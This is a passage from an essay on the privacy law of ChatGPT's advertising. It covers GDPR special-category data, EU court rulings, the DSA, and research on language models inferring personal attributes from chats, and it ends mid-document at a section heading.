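OpenAI uses "generic" for ads targeted based on the current chat. A refinancing offer shown under the question about keeping the house would therefore be a generic ad, if the placement rules allowed it.

OpenAI tells users that personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland, and Zoltan found this unchanged on 6 December. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI will ask people there to opt in before personalised ads begin, whereas Americans have to opt out. Consent would also cover targeting with information from advertisers. On paper, then, a sleep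 clinic should not be able to use an uploaded email address to target someone who has refused personalised ads. OpenAI leaves open whether the same is true outside Europe.

The policy does not mention special category data, the GDPR's term for the kinds of information it protects most strictly. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, also points out that the legal bases are the ones OpenAI itself claims, and that no regulator or court had assessed them at the time of the launch. Ireland's regulator would normally take the lead, because OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin, is responsible for these users' data.

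### Purposes and special categories

The principle of purpose limitation, which California's attorney general invoked against Healthline, also appears in Article 5 of the GDPR. A company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. To judge whether it may use the data for a new purpose without asking for consent, it has to consider how that purpose relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist.

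Article 9 also bans companies from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It has ten exceptions, which include explicit consent but not legitimate interests or the need to perform a contract. In practice, explicit consent is the only exception a company could use for advertising.

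OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to process prompts and produce answers, but a contract does not lift the ban in Article 9. When someone writes "I haven't slept" and asks for help, OpenAI therefore needs another justification even to reply. It could argue that a person who types a symptom and asks for advice has explicitly agreed to OpenAI processing it for that purpose. That argument seems fair for the answer, but it does not extend to using the symptom to show a mattress advertisement.

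### How far the Court of Justice has taken Article 9

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the ban broadly in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare possible conflicts of interest, and a public authority published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing of special category data, even though nobody had stated the person's sexual orientation, because a reader could deduce it from the name.

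The Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to health in October 2024, in case C-21/23. It held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy medicines online are health data, even though some customers are buying for someone else. Regulators have also used this approach against advertising. EDRi's *Why the Digital Omnibus puts GDPR and ePrivacy at risk* (2025), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, notes that Norway's regulator fined the dating app Grindr in 2021 for sharing data with advertisers. Being a Grindr user was enough to indicate someone's sexual orientation, much as being on BetterHelp's mailing list indicated that someone had sought therapy.

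On this reading, the late-night message contains special category data, although American health law protects almost nothing in it. "My husband" reveals the writer's sexual orientation to anyone who knows the writer's sex. The Court has not ruled on a remark like this, and a regulator might well hesitate to give the word "husband" the strictest protection in European data law. But it is hard to say how the remark differs from the Lithuanian declarations.

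In July 2023 the Court ruled in case C-252/21, a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. The authority had forbidden Meta to combine people's Facebook data with data about their visits to other websites unless they consented. The Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the company is trying to learn the sensitive fact, and whether or not the fact is correct. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item.

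The rule on mixed data fits chatbot conversations closely. OpenAI's advertising system converts a chat into numerical embeddings. If someone asks about running shoes and mentions their diabetes, the same numbers encode both, and the diabetes cannot be cleanly removed. OpenAI could delete the mention before the conversion, but its software would first have to find it. Even a minor remark can count as health data. In 2003 the Court held that a web page mentioning a woman's injured foot contained health data, so a sore knee presumably counts as well. OpenAI's rule that advertisements may still appear after a passing reference to a sensitive topic is therefore a legal risk in Europe.

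### Consent for profiles, legitimate interests for the current chat

The same judgment probably explains why OpenAI asks for consent before it personalises. Meta had argued that its contract with users, or its legitimate interests, allowed personalised advertising. The Court held that a contract justifies only the data processing that the service cannot do without, and that users of a free social network "cannot reasonably expect" the operator to use their data for personalised ads without their consent. For consent to be valid, users must be able to refuse this use and still get an equivalent service, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

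EU law limits the use of personal data for advertising even when the user has consented. In case C-446/21, decided in October 2024, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that he received ads aimed at gay people although he had not mentioned his orientation on his Facebook profile. The Court relied on data minimisation, the principle that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose, which applies whatever the legal basis. It held that a company may not use all the data it holds about a person for targeted advertising without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It also held that Schrems's mention of his orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow the company to use other data about it. If a European user accepted personalised ads in ChatGPT, that consent would not allow OpenAI to search five years of their conversations to target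 ads, though the Court did not specify an acceptable period.

Generic ads are harder to judge. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests do not override it. The interests OpenAI names are making AI "accessible to everyone" and helping advertisers reach people who may want their products. Regulators also partly support its approach. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, encouraged large platforms to offer people who refuse tracking a free version with ads that use little or no personal data, such as contextual ads. OpenAI's second option looks like a response to that suggestion.

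However, the regulators were thinking mainly of advertisements beside something the user reads, not something the user wrote. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe can reasonably expect an advertisement for pasta sauce, but someone who writes that their husband has left probably doesn't expect the company to use that sentence to choose among bids from lenders and lawyers, even if the service is free. Legitimate interests may therefore be a sound legal basis for using the first conversation to choose advertisements, but not the second. OpenAI's placement rules have to separate the two kinds of conversation, which gives the rules a legal function in Europe that they don't have in most American states.

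OpenAI cannot justify using health information for advertising by weighing its interests against those of users, so its software must be very good at recognising conversations about health. In a hypothetical example, Europeans on the two plans with ads hold 50 million conversations a day, and one in twenty mentions a health problem. If the software recognised 98% of those health conversations, it would still allow advertising in 50,000 of them a day.

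### A ban on platforms that misses the search engine

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than the GDPR by banning online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even if they consent. The BetterHelp order and Utah's chatbot law also prohibit a use of information regardless of consent.

Whether it protects ChatGPT's users depends on how ChatGPT is classified. On 31 August 2026, a week after the advertisements arrived, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. This was the first such designation for an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026), *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, and ChatGPT's search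 function had 159.1 million. The extra duties that come with designation apply from January 2027.

Article 26(3) binds only providers of online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store what users post and disseminate it to the public. The DSA defines search engines separately. The ban in Article 28(2) on profiling minors for advertising also binds only online platforms. Read literally, the designation puts ChatGPT in the DSA's most heavily regulated tier, but the two rules that deal most directly with its advertising don't apply to it.

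OpenAI might still run an online platform in part, because people can publish customised versions of ChatGPT for others to use, but an advertisement under a private conversation has little to do with that. OpenAI's duties as the provider of a very large search engine are a better basis for limiting such advertising. The DSA requires the company to assess the risks its service creates for fundamental rights, including data protection, and to examine its systems for selecting advertisements as part of that assessment. It must then reduce the risks it finds, if necessary by changing how it advertises. The Commission could treat targeting by illness as such a risk and press OpenAI to rule it out.

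That would take longer than applying a flat ban, and would first require settling a dispute over how far the duties extend beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If OpenAI could leave it out, the late-night message might fall outside the assessment because ChatGPT answered it without searching the web.

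OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its advertisements. For each one, the DSA requires the advertiser's name, the dates, the number of people reached and the main criteria used to target or exclude particular groups. An outsider could learn, for example, that a lender had targeted conversations about separation. The repository would be less useful for finding out what OpenAI's own models had inferred, since no advertiser chose those criteria. Researchers vetted by the authorities can also request internal data, so they could investigate whether painful chats influence later advertisements without creating hundreds of accounts.

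The gap in Article 26(3) makes little practical difference for now, because OpenAI doesn't build advertising profiles from Europeans' chats. It would matter once personalised ads arrived, because under the GDPR alone OpenAI could ask users for explicit consent to target ads using their conversations about illness. Article 26(3) bars platforms from targeting ads this way even with consent.

### Reading a diagnosis in order to leave it alone

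Placement rules require software to screen conversations, and it is unclear whether this screening itself breaches Article 9. If someone types "I was diagnosed on Tuesday", the software can mark the conversation as sensitive and show no advertisements, but only after reading the message.

The wording of the law suggests that it has processed special category data. The GDPR's definition of processing takes in almost anything a computer can do with information, including consulting it and erasing it. A good purpose is no defence, since the Court held in the Meta case that Article 9 does not depend on what the company is aiming at. The mark is also new information about the user. And it may not matter that the software needs only a fraction of a second. Germany's Constitutional Court once held that police cameras which checked number plates and instantly deleted those of innocent drivers did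 not interfere with the drivers' rights. In 2018 it changed its mind. (That case was about the police and the German constitution, so it is only an analogy.)

However, the strict reading would require a spam filter that reads emails about cancer to have each sender's explicit consent, which hardly anyone thinks it needs. The Court has also departed from a literal reading of Article 9 where that reading would make an ordinary service impossible. In 2019 it accepted that a search engine cannot check every page for sensitive facts before indexing it, and applied the ban only within the company's responsibilities, powers and capabilities.

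A December 2025 judgment in case C-492/23 is even more helpful. Somebody had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and refuse those that lack a justification. Since the GDPR can require a company to look for sensitive data in order to protect people, it probably does not also forbid the company from looking for that purpose.

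The spam filter is a weak example because it isn't designed to detect whether the sender is ill, whereas detecting facts of that kind is the sole purpose of a sensitivity filter. The EDPB draws this distinction in its guidance on video surveillance. Footage of a person in a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but it becomes so if someone processes it to deduce a sensitive fact. By that standard, a company that takes the care to filter out sensitive conversations has to justify doing so, while a company that doesn't filter has no such processing to justify.

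If the filter does process special category data, none of the exceptions fits it well. The user has not made the diagnosis public, and no EU law specifically authorises screening chats for advertising. OpenAI could ask for explicit consent, but users who refused would get unfiltered advertisements unless the company stopped using their conversations to choose advertisements.

On balance, the rulings suggest that a court would find that data processing had occurred and then look for a way to permit it. Regulators are unlikely to start with a company that detects a diagnosis in a conversation, shows no ads and keeps no record of it. The legal risk comes from storing the label that marks the conversation as sensitive, or from using it for any purpose other than withholding ads.

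A company can also avoid creating such a mark by showing advertisements only in conversations about a few harmless subjects, such as recipes and hotels, instead of searching for sensitive conversations to exclude. If 80 of 1,000 conversations are about health, a filter for sensitive subjects might block 100 conversations, of which 78, or 78%, are about health. If the company instead allowed advertisements only in 300 conversations about harmless subjects, the other 700 might include all 80 about health. A conversation without advertisements would then have only an 11% chance of being about health, barely above the 8% for all conversations. The software would still have read every message, so this doesn't fully satisfy the strict reading. The company would also lose money by not advertising in the 700 conversations, most of which are not sensitive.

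### Where the GDPR resembles contextual integrity

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation treats secondary use of data much as Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity does. A company that wants to reuse data must consider "the context in which the personal data have been collected", in particular its relationship with the person. The main difference is that the GDPR lets the company define the purpose, provided it is legitimate. OpenAI's European policy now lists personalised advertising among its purposes. Advertising is a new purpose for chats that people typed before the policy changed, but for later chats OpenAI can say that it announced the purpose beforehand. In contextual integrity, the purpose comes from what people use the conversation for, so a company cannot change it by amending its policy.

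The fixed list in Article 9 depends on one of Nissenbaum's five parameters, the type of information, and takes little account of the others. This can produce odd results. European law may give strict protection to the phrase "since my husband left" because it indicates the writer's sexual orientation, even though the painful part is that he left.

Information about a person's debts is not on the Article 9 list, but it is personal data. A company that relied on legitimate interests to choose advertisements using this information would have to show that the user's interests did not override its own, and a lender's interest in finding desperate borrowers should fail that test. But the company could use the information if the user gave ordinary consent.

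Fixed categories have an advantage that Diamantis might appreciate, because a court can apply them without deciding whether an assistant is more like a library or a shop. A diagnosis remains health data however accustomed people become to seeing advertisements beside it. Tests of reasonable expectation are more exposed to gradual change, though the Court has resisted it so far. By 2023 Facebook had been personalising advertisements for well over a decade, and few users can have been unaware of it. The Court nevertheless held that they could not reasonably expect it without their consent, evidently meaning what they were entitled to expect.

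### The Digital Omnibus

In late 2025 the European Commission came close to narrowing Article 9 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a draft limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a protected fact. Explicit statements would have stayed protected, but not inferences from behaviour such as visits to a health clinic. The change would largely have reversed the Lithuanian ruling.

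Much of what people tell an assistant would have stayed protected because they state it outright, as in "I was diagnosed on Tuesday." But a company that wanted to advertise to the ill could have ignored such statements and used what its models inferred from other data, such as a label of "poor sleeper" based on the hours at which someone writes.

The Commission removed the change before it published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, was "quite relieved". The published proposal contained another change that would have mattered to advertisers. According to EDRi, it would have let an organisation treat information as non-personal if that organisation could not identify anyone from it, even if others could.

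The member states rejected that. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position on 21 October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data. The position would allow the use of sensitive data, with safeguards, for training AI models and for biometric checks. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027. The final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has done so.

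Parliament's position is hard to predict. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft report that would strengthen privacy protections. But noyb, the campaign group that Schrems chairs, analysed more than 1,000 amendments in its *Ranking* and found that the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, had proposed many that would weaken those protections. Until the institutions agree, Article 9 continues to apply as the Court has interpreted it.

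The package includes a proposal by the Commission that bears on the screening of chats, a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, the exception would apply only where the company "does not aim to process" special category data but some of it is "residually processed". This could cover a system that comes across a diagnosis while matching recipes to advertisements. It is a poor fit for a filter designed to find diagnoses, because processing that data is the filter's purpose. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the exception subject to conditions and asked for a clearer scope, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

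A clearer text could allow a company to detect special category data solely to keep them out of advertising, and require it to delete the result immediately. It should also cover systems that learn from sales data which users to show a mattress advertisement, because their owners could truthfully say that nobody intended to process health data.

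## Sensitive facts inferred from ordinary remarks

Suppose, in the fortnight after the late-night message, the writer asks ChatGPT how to halve a lasagne recipe, how to take a name off an electricity bill, and whether a ten-year-old can walk home from school alone. None of these questions is about a sensitive topic, but together they suggest that an adult has just left the household. A company could delete the original message and ban advertising based on family breakdown, and still end up showing the writer advertisements for divorce lawyers because of these questions.

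### What models can work out from forum posts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive test of how well general-purpose language models infer personal details from text. They collected 520 profiles, containing 5,814 comments, from the discussion site Reddit and looked in each profile for eight attributes, including age, income and location. They asked nine models to infer the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. In an example based on the data, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

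Deleting the obvious clues only partly prevented these inferences. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, ages, dates, sums of money and words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy nearly halved, from 85% to 44%, where people had more or less stated an attribute, but fell only from 78% to 64% where a human reader had needed some reasoning to infer it.

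The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader on profiles where there was something to infer, not the share of Reddit users it could profile. The researchers drew the comments from 381 forums that they expected to be revealing, set the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, and kept only the answers they were quite certain of. A human reader took about 240 times as long and cost 100 times as much, which matters for an advertising system that covers hundreds of millions of people.

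### What they can work out from real chats

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better data for judging assistants. In February 2026, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and answered a survey about themselves, so the correct answers came from the users. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download.

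They report F1 scores, which combine precision (how often the model is right when it gives a certain answer) with recall (how many of the people with that attribute it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When the model answered "female", for example, it was right 76% of the time, but it identified only 50% of the women, so its F1 score for women was about 0.6. The scores in the table are averages over the possible answers, weighted by how many people each answer applies to. A perfect score is 1. The columns use different measures and answer options, so they are not directly comparable.

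| Attribute | Reddit profiles, GPT-4 (accuracy) | ChatGPT histories, 1,057 users (F1) | ChatGPT histories, 212 Indian users (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 97.8% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | – | – |
| Location (country only, for ChatGPT) | 86.2% | 0.86 | – |
| Age | 78.3% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Education | 67.8% | – | 0.78 |
| Income | 62.5% | – | 0.56 |
| Religion | – | – | 0.71 |
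| Vote in the 2024 election | – | – | 0.52 |

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The Brazilian users wrote in Portuguese, which revealed their country regardless of what the filter removed. Of the 212 Indian users, 174 were men, so a model that always answered "male" would have scored well. If 80% of the Indian users were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, always answering "Hindu" would have scored 0.71, the same as the model. The gender and age results for the larger group are stronger evidence. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.52 for gender and 0.23 for age, and the model clearly beat both.

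The model's errors followed stereotypes. In its explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An advertising system that relied on the same stereotypes would expose sensitive facts about people who fit them and misclassify the rest, who might never see an advertisement for a suitable job or loan.

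ChatGPT also keeps conclusions about its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026), an analysis of memory entries that Taheri and colleagues cite, found that 52% of the entries contained psychological insights about the user. Since 84% of all entries were grounded directly in what people had told ChatGPT, most were probably closer to notes than to guesses. But a lender could still use a note like "feels guilty about money", even if the user had more or less said it.

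### From a correct guess to an advertisement

Both experiments tested inferences about lasting facts such as age and income, so they don't establish how well a model would detect pregnancy or grief. Neither tested an advertising system, and they can't show that any company makes these inferences to sell advertising.

An inference can be useful to an advertiser even when it is usually wrong. Suppose that 20,000 of a million users are pregnant, and that a system flags 50,000 people, of whom 10,000 are. Four out of five flags are wrong, but a flagged user is still ten times as likely to be pregnant as the average user, and a company selling prams would gladly pay to reach that group. The 40,000 people flagged by mistake would see the ads too, and some of them may have asked about symptoms because they had miscarried.

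A system may also act on a sensitive fact without naming it. In 2022 Meta removed the options that let Facebook advertisers target people by health causes, sexual orientation, religious practices or political beliefs. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the advertisements that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen, which had been shown over 435,000 times. The model inferred the users' education, employment status and party preference more accurately than guesses based on census figures. It could do this only because Facebook showed different people different advertisements. Advertisers' remaining choices, such as age and location, may explain part of the difference, but Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to software that learns which people respond to which advertisements. Such software can still find Labor voters, for example, when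 advertisers can no longer select them directly.

Advertisers can also draw inferences from only the totals a platform reports. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) describes a meal-kit company that runs two versions of an advertisement for busy people, one of which shows a toddler. If that version sells more, the company learns that many busy people who want quick meals are parents, and it can test another trait next time. The paper proves that any advertising system useful enough for such comparisons must reveal something about the groups it reaches, even if it hides every individual. OpenAI's promise to give advertisers only totals therefore protects the writer's identity much better than it protects facts about separated people as a group.

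### OpenAI's promise about inferring characteristics

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version of 18 May, contains this sentence: "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." This limits the data OpenAI may draw inferences from, but not what it may infer. OpenAI could not derive a label from "I haven't slept", which is health data, but the sentence does not rule out inferring "poor sleeper" from recipe questions sent at 4 a.m. every day.

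The wording echoes an exemption in California's privacy act. Californians can tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive information only if the company processes it to infer characteristics about them. The sentence appears among the policy's disclosures for particular US states, so OpenAI probably included it mainly to show that it qualifies for the exemption. The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the company's placement rules, which require software to recognise a grieving user, though OpenAI could reply that the software classifies the conversation and not the person.

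If two ConductAtlas change records are right, the sentence was missing from the policy for about ten days in spring 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found an earlier version of the sentence in a copy of the policy from 10 March (ConductAtlas' *No Sensitive Data Inference Processing* (2026)). One ConductAtlas *Change record* (2026) lists it as deleted on 22 April, and a second *Change record* (2026) lists it as added between 1 and 2 May. Software wrote the summaries in these records, and nobody checked them. During the gap, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, OpenAI told users that it was sharing cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners to promote its own products elsewhere. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used the gap to make inferences it had previously ruled out. An editing mistake is at least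 as likely, and users would have had no easy way to notice either the mistake or the inferences.

### Four ways to draw the line

Lawmakers most often define sensitive data by category. Article 9 of the GDPR and Meta's seven topics are both lists of categories, and some laws extend such lists to inferred facts. A fixed list resists gradual drift, but ordinary data can reveal facts that fall under it, as when a holiday in Mecca reveals a religion or a running plan for heart patients reveals an illness. If ordinary data can reveal almost anything on the list, a court must either protect only what people state outright, which leaves the writer's three questions unprotected, or treat nearly all data as sensitive.

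Solove's 2024 article *Data Is What Data Does* concludes from this that the law should not regulate data by sensitive category. It argues that nobody can tell how dangerous information is by looking at the information alone, so the law should regulate according to how companies use it and the harm or risk that results. Under this approach, a company may sell running shoes to a heart patient but may not help an insurer avoid that patient. However, someone has to predict the harm beforehand, usually the company that hopes to profit. Many of the harms are also small, spread over millions of people and hard to trace to one advertisement.

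Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposed a different test for inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result. This would help the women whom Llama took for men. The test works less well for intimate facts, because a woman wrongly labeled "pregnant" can correct the label only by telling the company the truth about her body. If the label is true, she has nothing to correct, and the method's reliability has made the intrusion worse. The acceptability requirement could still exclude the inference, but a regulator would need some other theory to decide what is acceptable.

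In a 2019 article, Nissenbaum described what she called the data food chain, in which companies derive higher-order information, such as an illness, from lower-order data, such as purchases. She asked whether the norms for the lower-order data are enough to govern what companies infer from it. On her theory, an inferred illness is a different flow from the shopping list because the type of information has changed, so permission for the shopping list does not extend to the illness.

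In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this. They showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were generally comfortable with the assistant's provider making and using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers using them. Some wanted false inferences corrected, which Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would allow. Others accepted that an inference was true but wanted to restrict who could use it, which a right of correction wouldn't let them do. The result differs from Tran and colleagues' survey, in which the recipient made no significant difference. Perhaps people distinguish more between recipients when they see real inferences about themselves, but a sample of 18 is too small to establish that.

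Nissenbaum recognised a technical weakness in her own approach. Raw signals such as mouse clicks seem to have no meaning, so norms about types of information do not apply to them. The embeddings in OpenAI's advertising system, which are lists of numbers, raise a similar problem. If the system matches one list to another and shows the user a lawyer's advertisement, it may be impossible to identify when "separated" became a piece of information about that user.

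### Ten inferences compared

The table applies each approach to a company that infers a fact from ordinary questions and, without being asked, uses it to choose advertisements. "Category" means the list in Article 9, and "allow" means that the approach gives no special reason to stop the company. Some verdicts are debatable, especially in the middle rows.

| Inference | Category | Harm and risk | Reasonable inference | Context |
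|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar |
| Depression | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar |
| Sexual orientation | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar |
| Immigration status | Allow | Bar | Bar | Bar |
| Debt distress | Allow | Bar for expensive credit | Bar | Bar |
| Loneliness | Allow | Depends on the product | Bar: hard to verify | Bar |
| Recent bereavement | Allow | Depends on the product | Allow if reliable | Bar |
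| A relative's illness | Bar | Depends on the product | Bar: the relative cannot challenge it | Bar |
| An interest in running | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A planned holiday | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The approaches agree on five of the ten. A company that wanted to avoid controversy could bar advertising based on pregnancy, depression or sexual orientation, and allow advertising based on running or holidays, without choosing an approach.

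The category approach disagrees with the other three on immigration status and debt distress, which is a good reason to add both to its list of sensitive categories. Several American states already count immigration status as sensitive. Sellers of fraudulent visa services could target a person who asks which documents an employer may demand, and that person would have good reason not to complain to the authorities afterwards. Advertisers can already buy audiences defined by debt. Hogan and colleagues quote the names of real advertising audiences, including "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant" and "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests".

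The approaches differ most on bereavement. A death is easy to verify, so there is little reason to object on grounds of reliability. Whether the advertisement does harm depends on whether it comes from a florist or from a firm that buys inherited houses cheaply. Context gives the strongest reason to rule it out, because someone who asks for help with a eulogy wants to honour the dead and has not invited a sales pitch. That seems right, and the florist would lose little business, since a mourner who wants flowers can ask for them.

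When a remark reveals a relative's illness, the harm test may cover only the user. A daughter who asks how to bathe her father after his stroke might welcome an advertisement for a bath seat. Her father might not want his condition to influence what a company shows on the family tablet, and nobody has asked him. If she asked for product suggestions, that would justify using the fact for that one answer, but not keeping a label on either of them.

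### Vulnerable for one night

Most entries on these lists describe lasting conditions. The writer of the late-night message is exhausted and frightened at two in the morning, but may be neither ill nor poor, and may be able to compare mortgages calmly by the following week. A lender who reaches the writer that night gains as much from the timing as from any fact about the household.

People tell assistants about passing states of mind far more often than they disclose diagnoses. Of the messages in which Zaman and Garimella found personal information, 11.6% concerned the user's mood, mental state or personality, and 1.4% concerned mental health. A rule that covers only mental illness could therefore miss most of what an assistant learns about how people feel. Advertisers are interested in such states, and Hogan and colleagues mention an audience that is "receptive to emotional messaging".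 In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state.

The four approaches differ in how well they cover temporary emotional states. A list of lasting traits omits them. A right to challenge an inference comes too late, because the state has passed before anyone can contest the label "distressed". The context approach helps if the person was seeking comfort or advice. The harm approach fits best because it can count the person's reduced ability to judge an offer as part of the risk.

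Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities deciding whether a trader used undue influence must consider whether it knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. But a lender advertising in ChatGPT doesn't know who sees its offer or why, so it could truthfully deny knowingly exploiting anyone. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A single sleepless night may not count as such a situation.

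A serious objection to making vulnerability a ground for limits is that advertising has always tried to reach people when they need something, often to their benefit. Someone locked out at midnight is cold, anxious and in a hurry, and wants to see an advertisement for a locksmith. A company that tried to protect people from their own moods would also have to monitor those moods, and it might withhold useful offers from adults who were merely sad.

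The locksmith's case differs from the lender's because the person has asked for a locksmith, or for something only a locksmith can provide, and waiting until morning would defeat the purpose. The writer asked only whether the house was affordable, and a fair refinancing offer will be just as useful on Thursday. Requiring that the person has asked to see such offers, as with loans, would therefore work here too, and the system can usually check this from the wording of the request without estimating anyone's mood. United States consumer law already uses delay in a similar way, generally giving people who buy from a door-to-door seller three business days to cancel, whether or not they were upset when they signed.

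## Tests of whether models keep information in its context

A rule about what an advertising system may infer is of little use unless someone can check whether the software follows it. Computer scientists have tried for twenty years to turn contextual integrity into something a machine can check. They began with formal logic and now mostly test language models.

### One norm written in logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), an early and influential paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, expressed norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Many privacy rules depend on that order. For example, a rule may require a patient's consent before a hospital shares a record.

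Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, later gave a simplified norm modelled on HIPAA. In plainer notation, it looks like this:

```
sends(a, b, m, time) AND contains(m, q, t)
  →  NOT health(t)
  OR (doctor_of(b, q, time) AND purpose(m, treatment))
  OR consented_before(q, a, b, t, time)
```

Whenever a sends b a message m with information of type t about person q, at least one of the last three lines must be true: the information is not about health, b is q's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or q agreed beforehand.

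Suppose the writer of the late-night message tells an assistant "I haven't slept", and the company passes this to its advertising system. The information is about health and the recipient is not a doctor, so the norm permits the flow only if the writer consented. In this notation, whoever writes the norm must decide whether consent matters, and someone who thinks it shouldn't can delete the last line for advertising. But the norm applies only when one party sends something to another. If a programmer models the AI company as a single party, passing the message to its advertising system doesn't count as sending it, and the computer will find no violation.

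*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates the parts of HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act that govern the transmission of information into formal logic. It separates positive norms, which permit a flow if a condition holds, from negative norms, which forbid a flow unless a condition holds. A lawful flow satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative one. HIPAA has 58 positive norms and seven negative ones, so it forbids any flow it does not list. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act has only negative norms, so it permits any flow it does not forbid.

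The translation also exposed a loophole in the financial act. The act limits what an outside company may do with customer information it received from a bank. Read literally, it sets no such limit on a company that gets the information from that outside company instead of from a bank.

DeYoung and colleagues estimated that a computer could enforce 12 of the 15 clauses in the financial act, and 47 of the 84 in HIPAA, with little or no human auditing of each transmission. However, they left people to decide what a message contains, and Datta and colleagues left people to decide its purpose. People might manage this for hospital records with labelled fields, but not for millions of chats in which users describe their troubles in their own words.

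The logic also takes the norms as given, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out, so someone has to supply them. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) derives them from a survey. The team, which included Nissenbaum, used 1,400 questions and more than 450 participants to find out which flows people accept at a university, such as a professor telling a teaching assistant a student's grade. They turned the flows that enough people approved into rules, and a program could then check whether those rules together allowed something that people had rejected. The researchers saw the system's ability to update itself as expectations changed as an advantage. For advertising it would be a drawback, because it would automate the drift that Diamantis predicts.

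### Asking a model for a verdict

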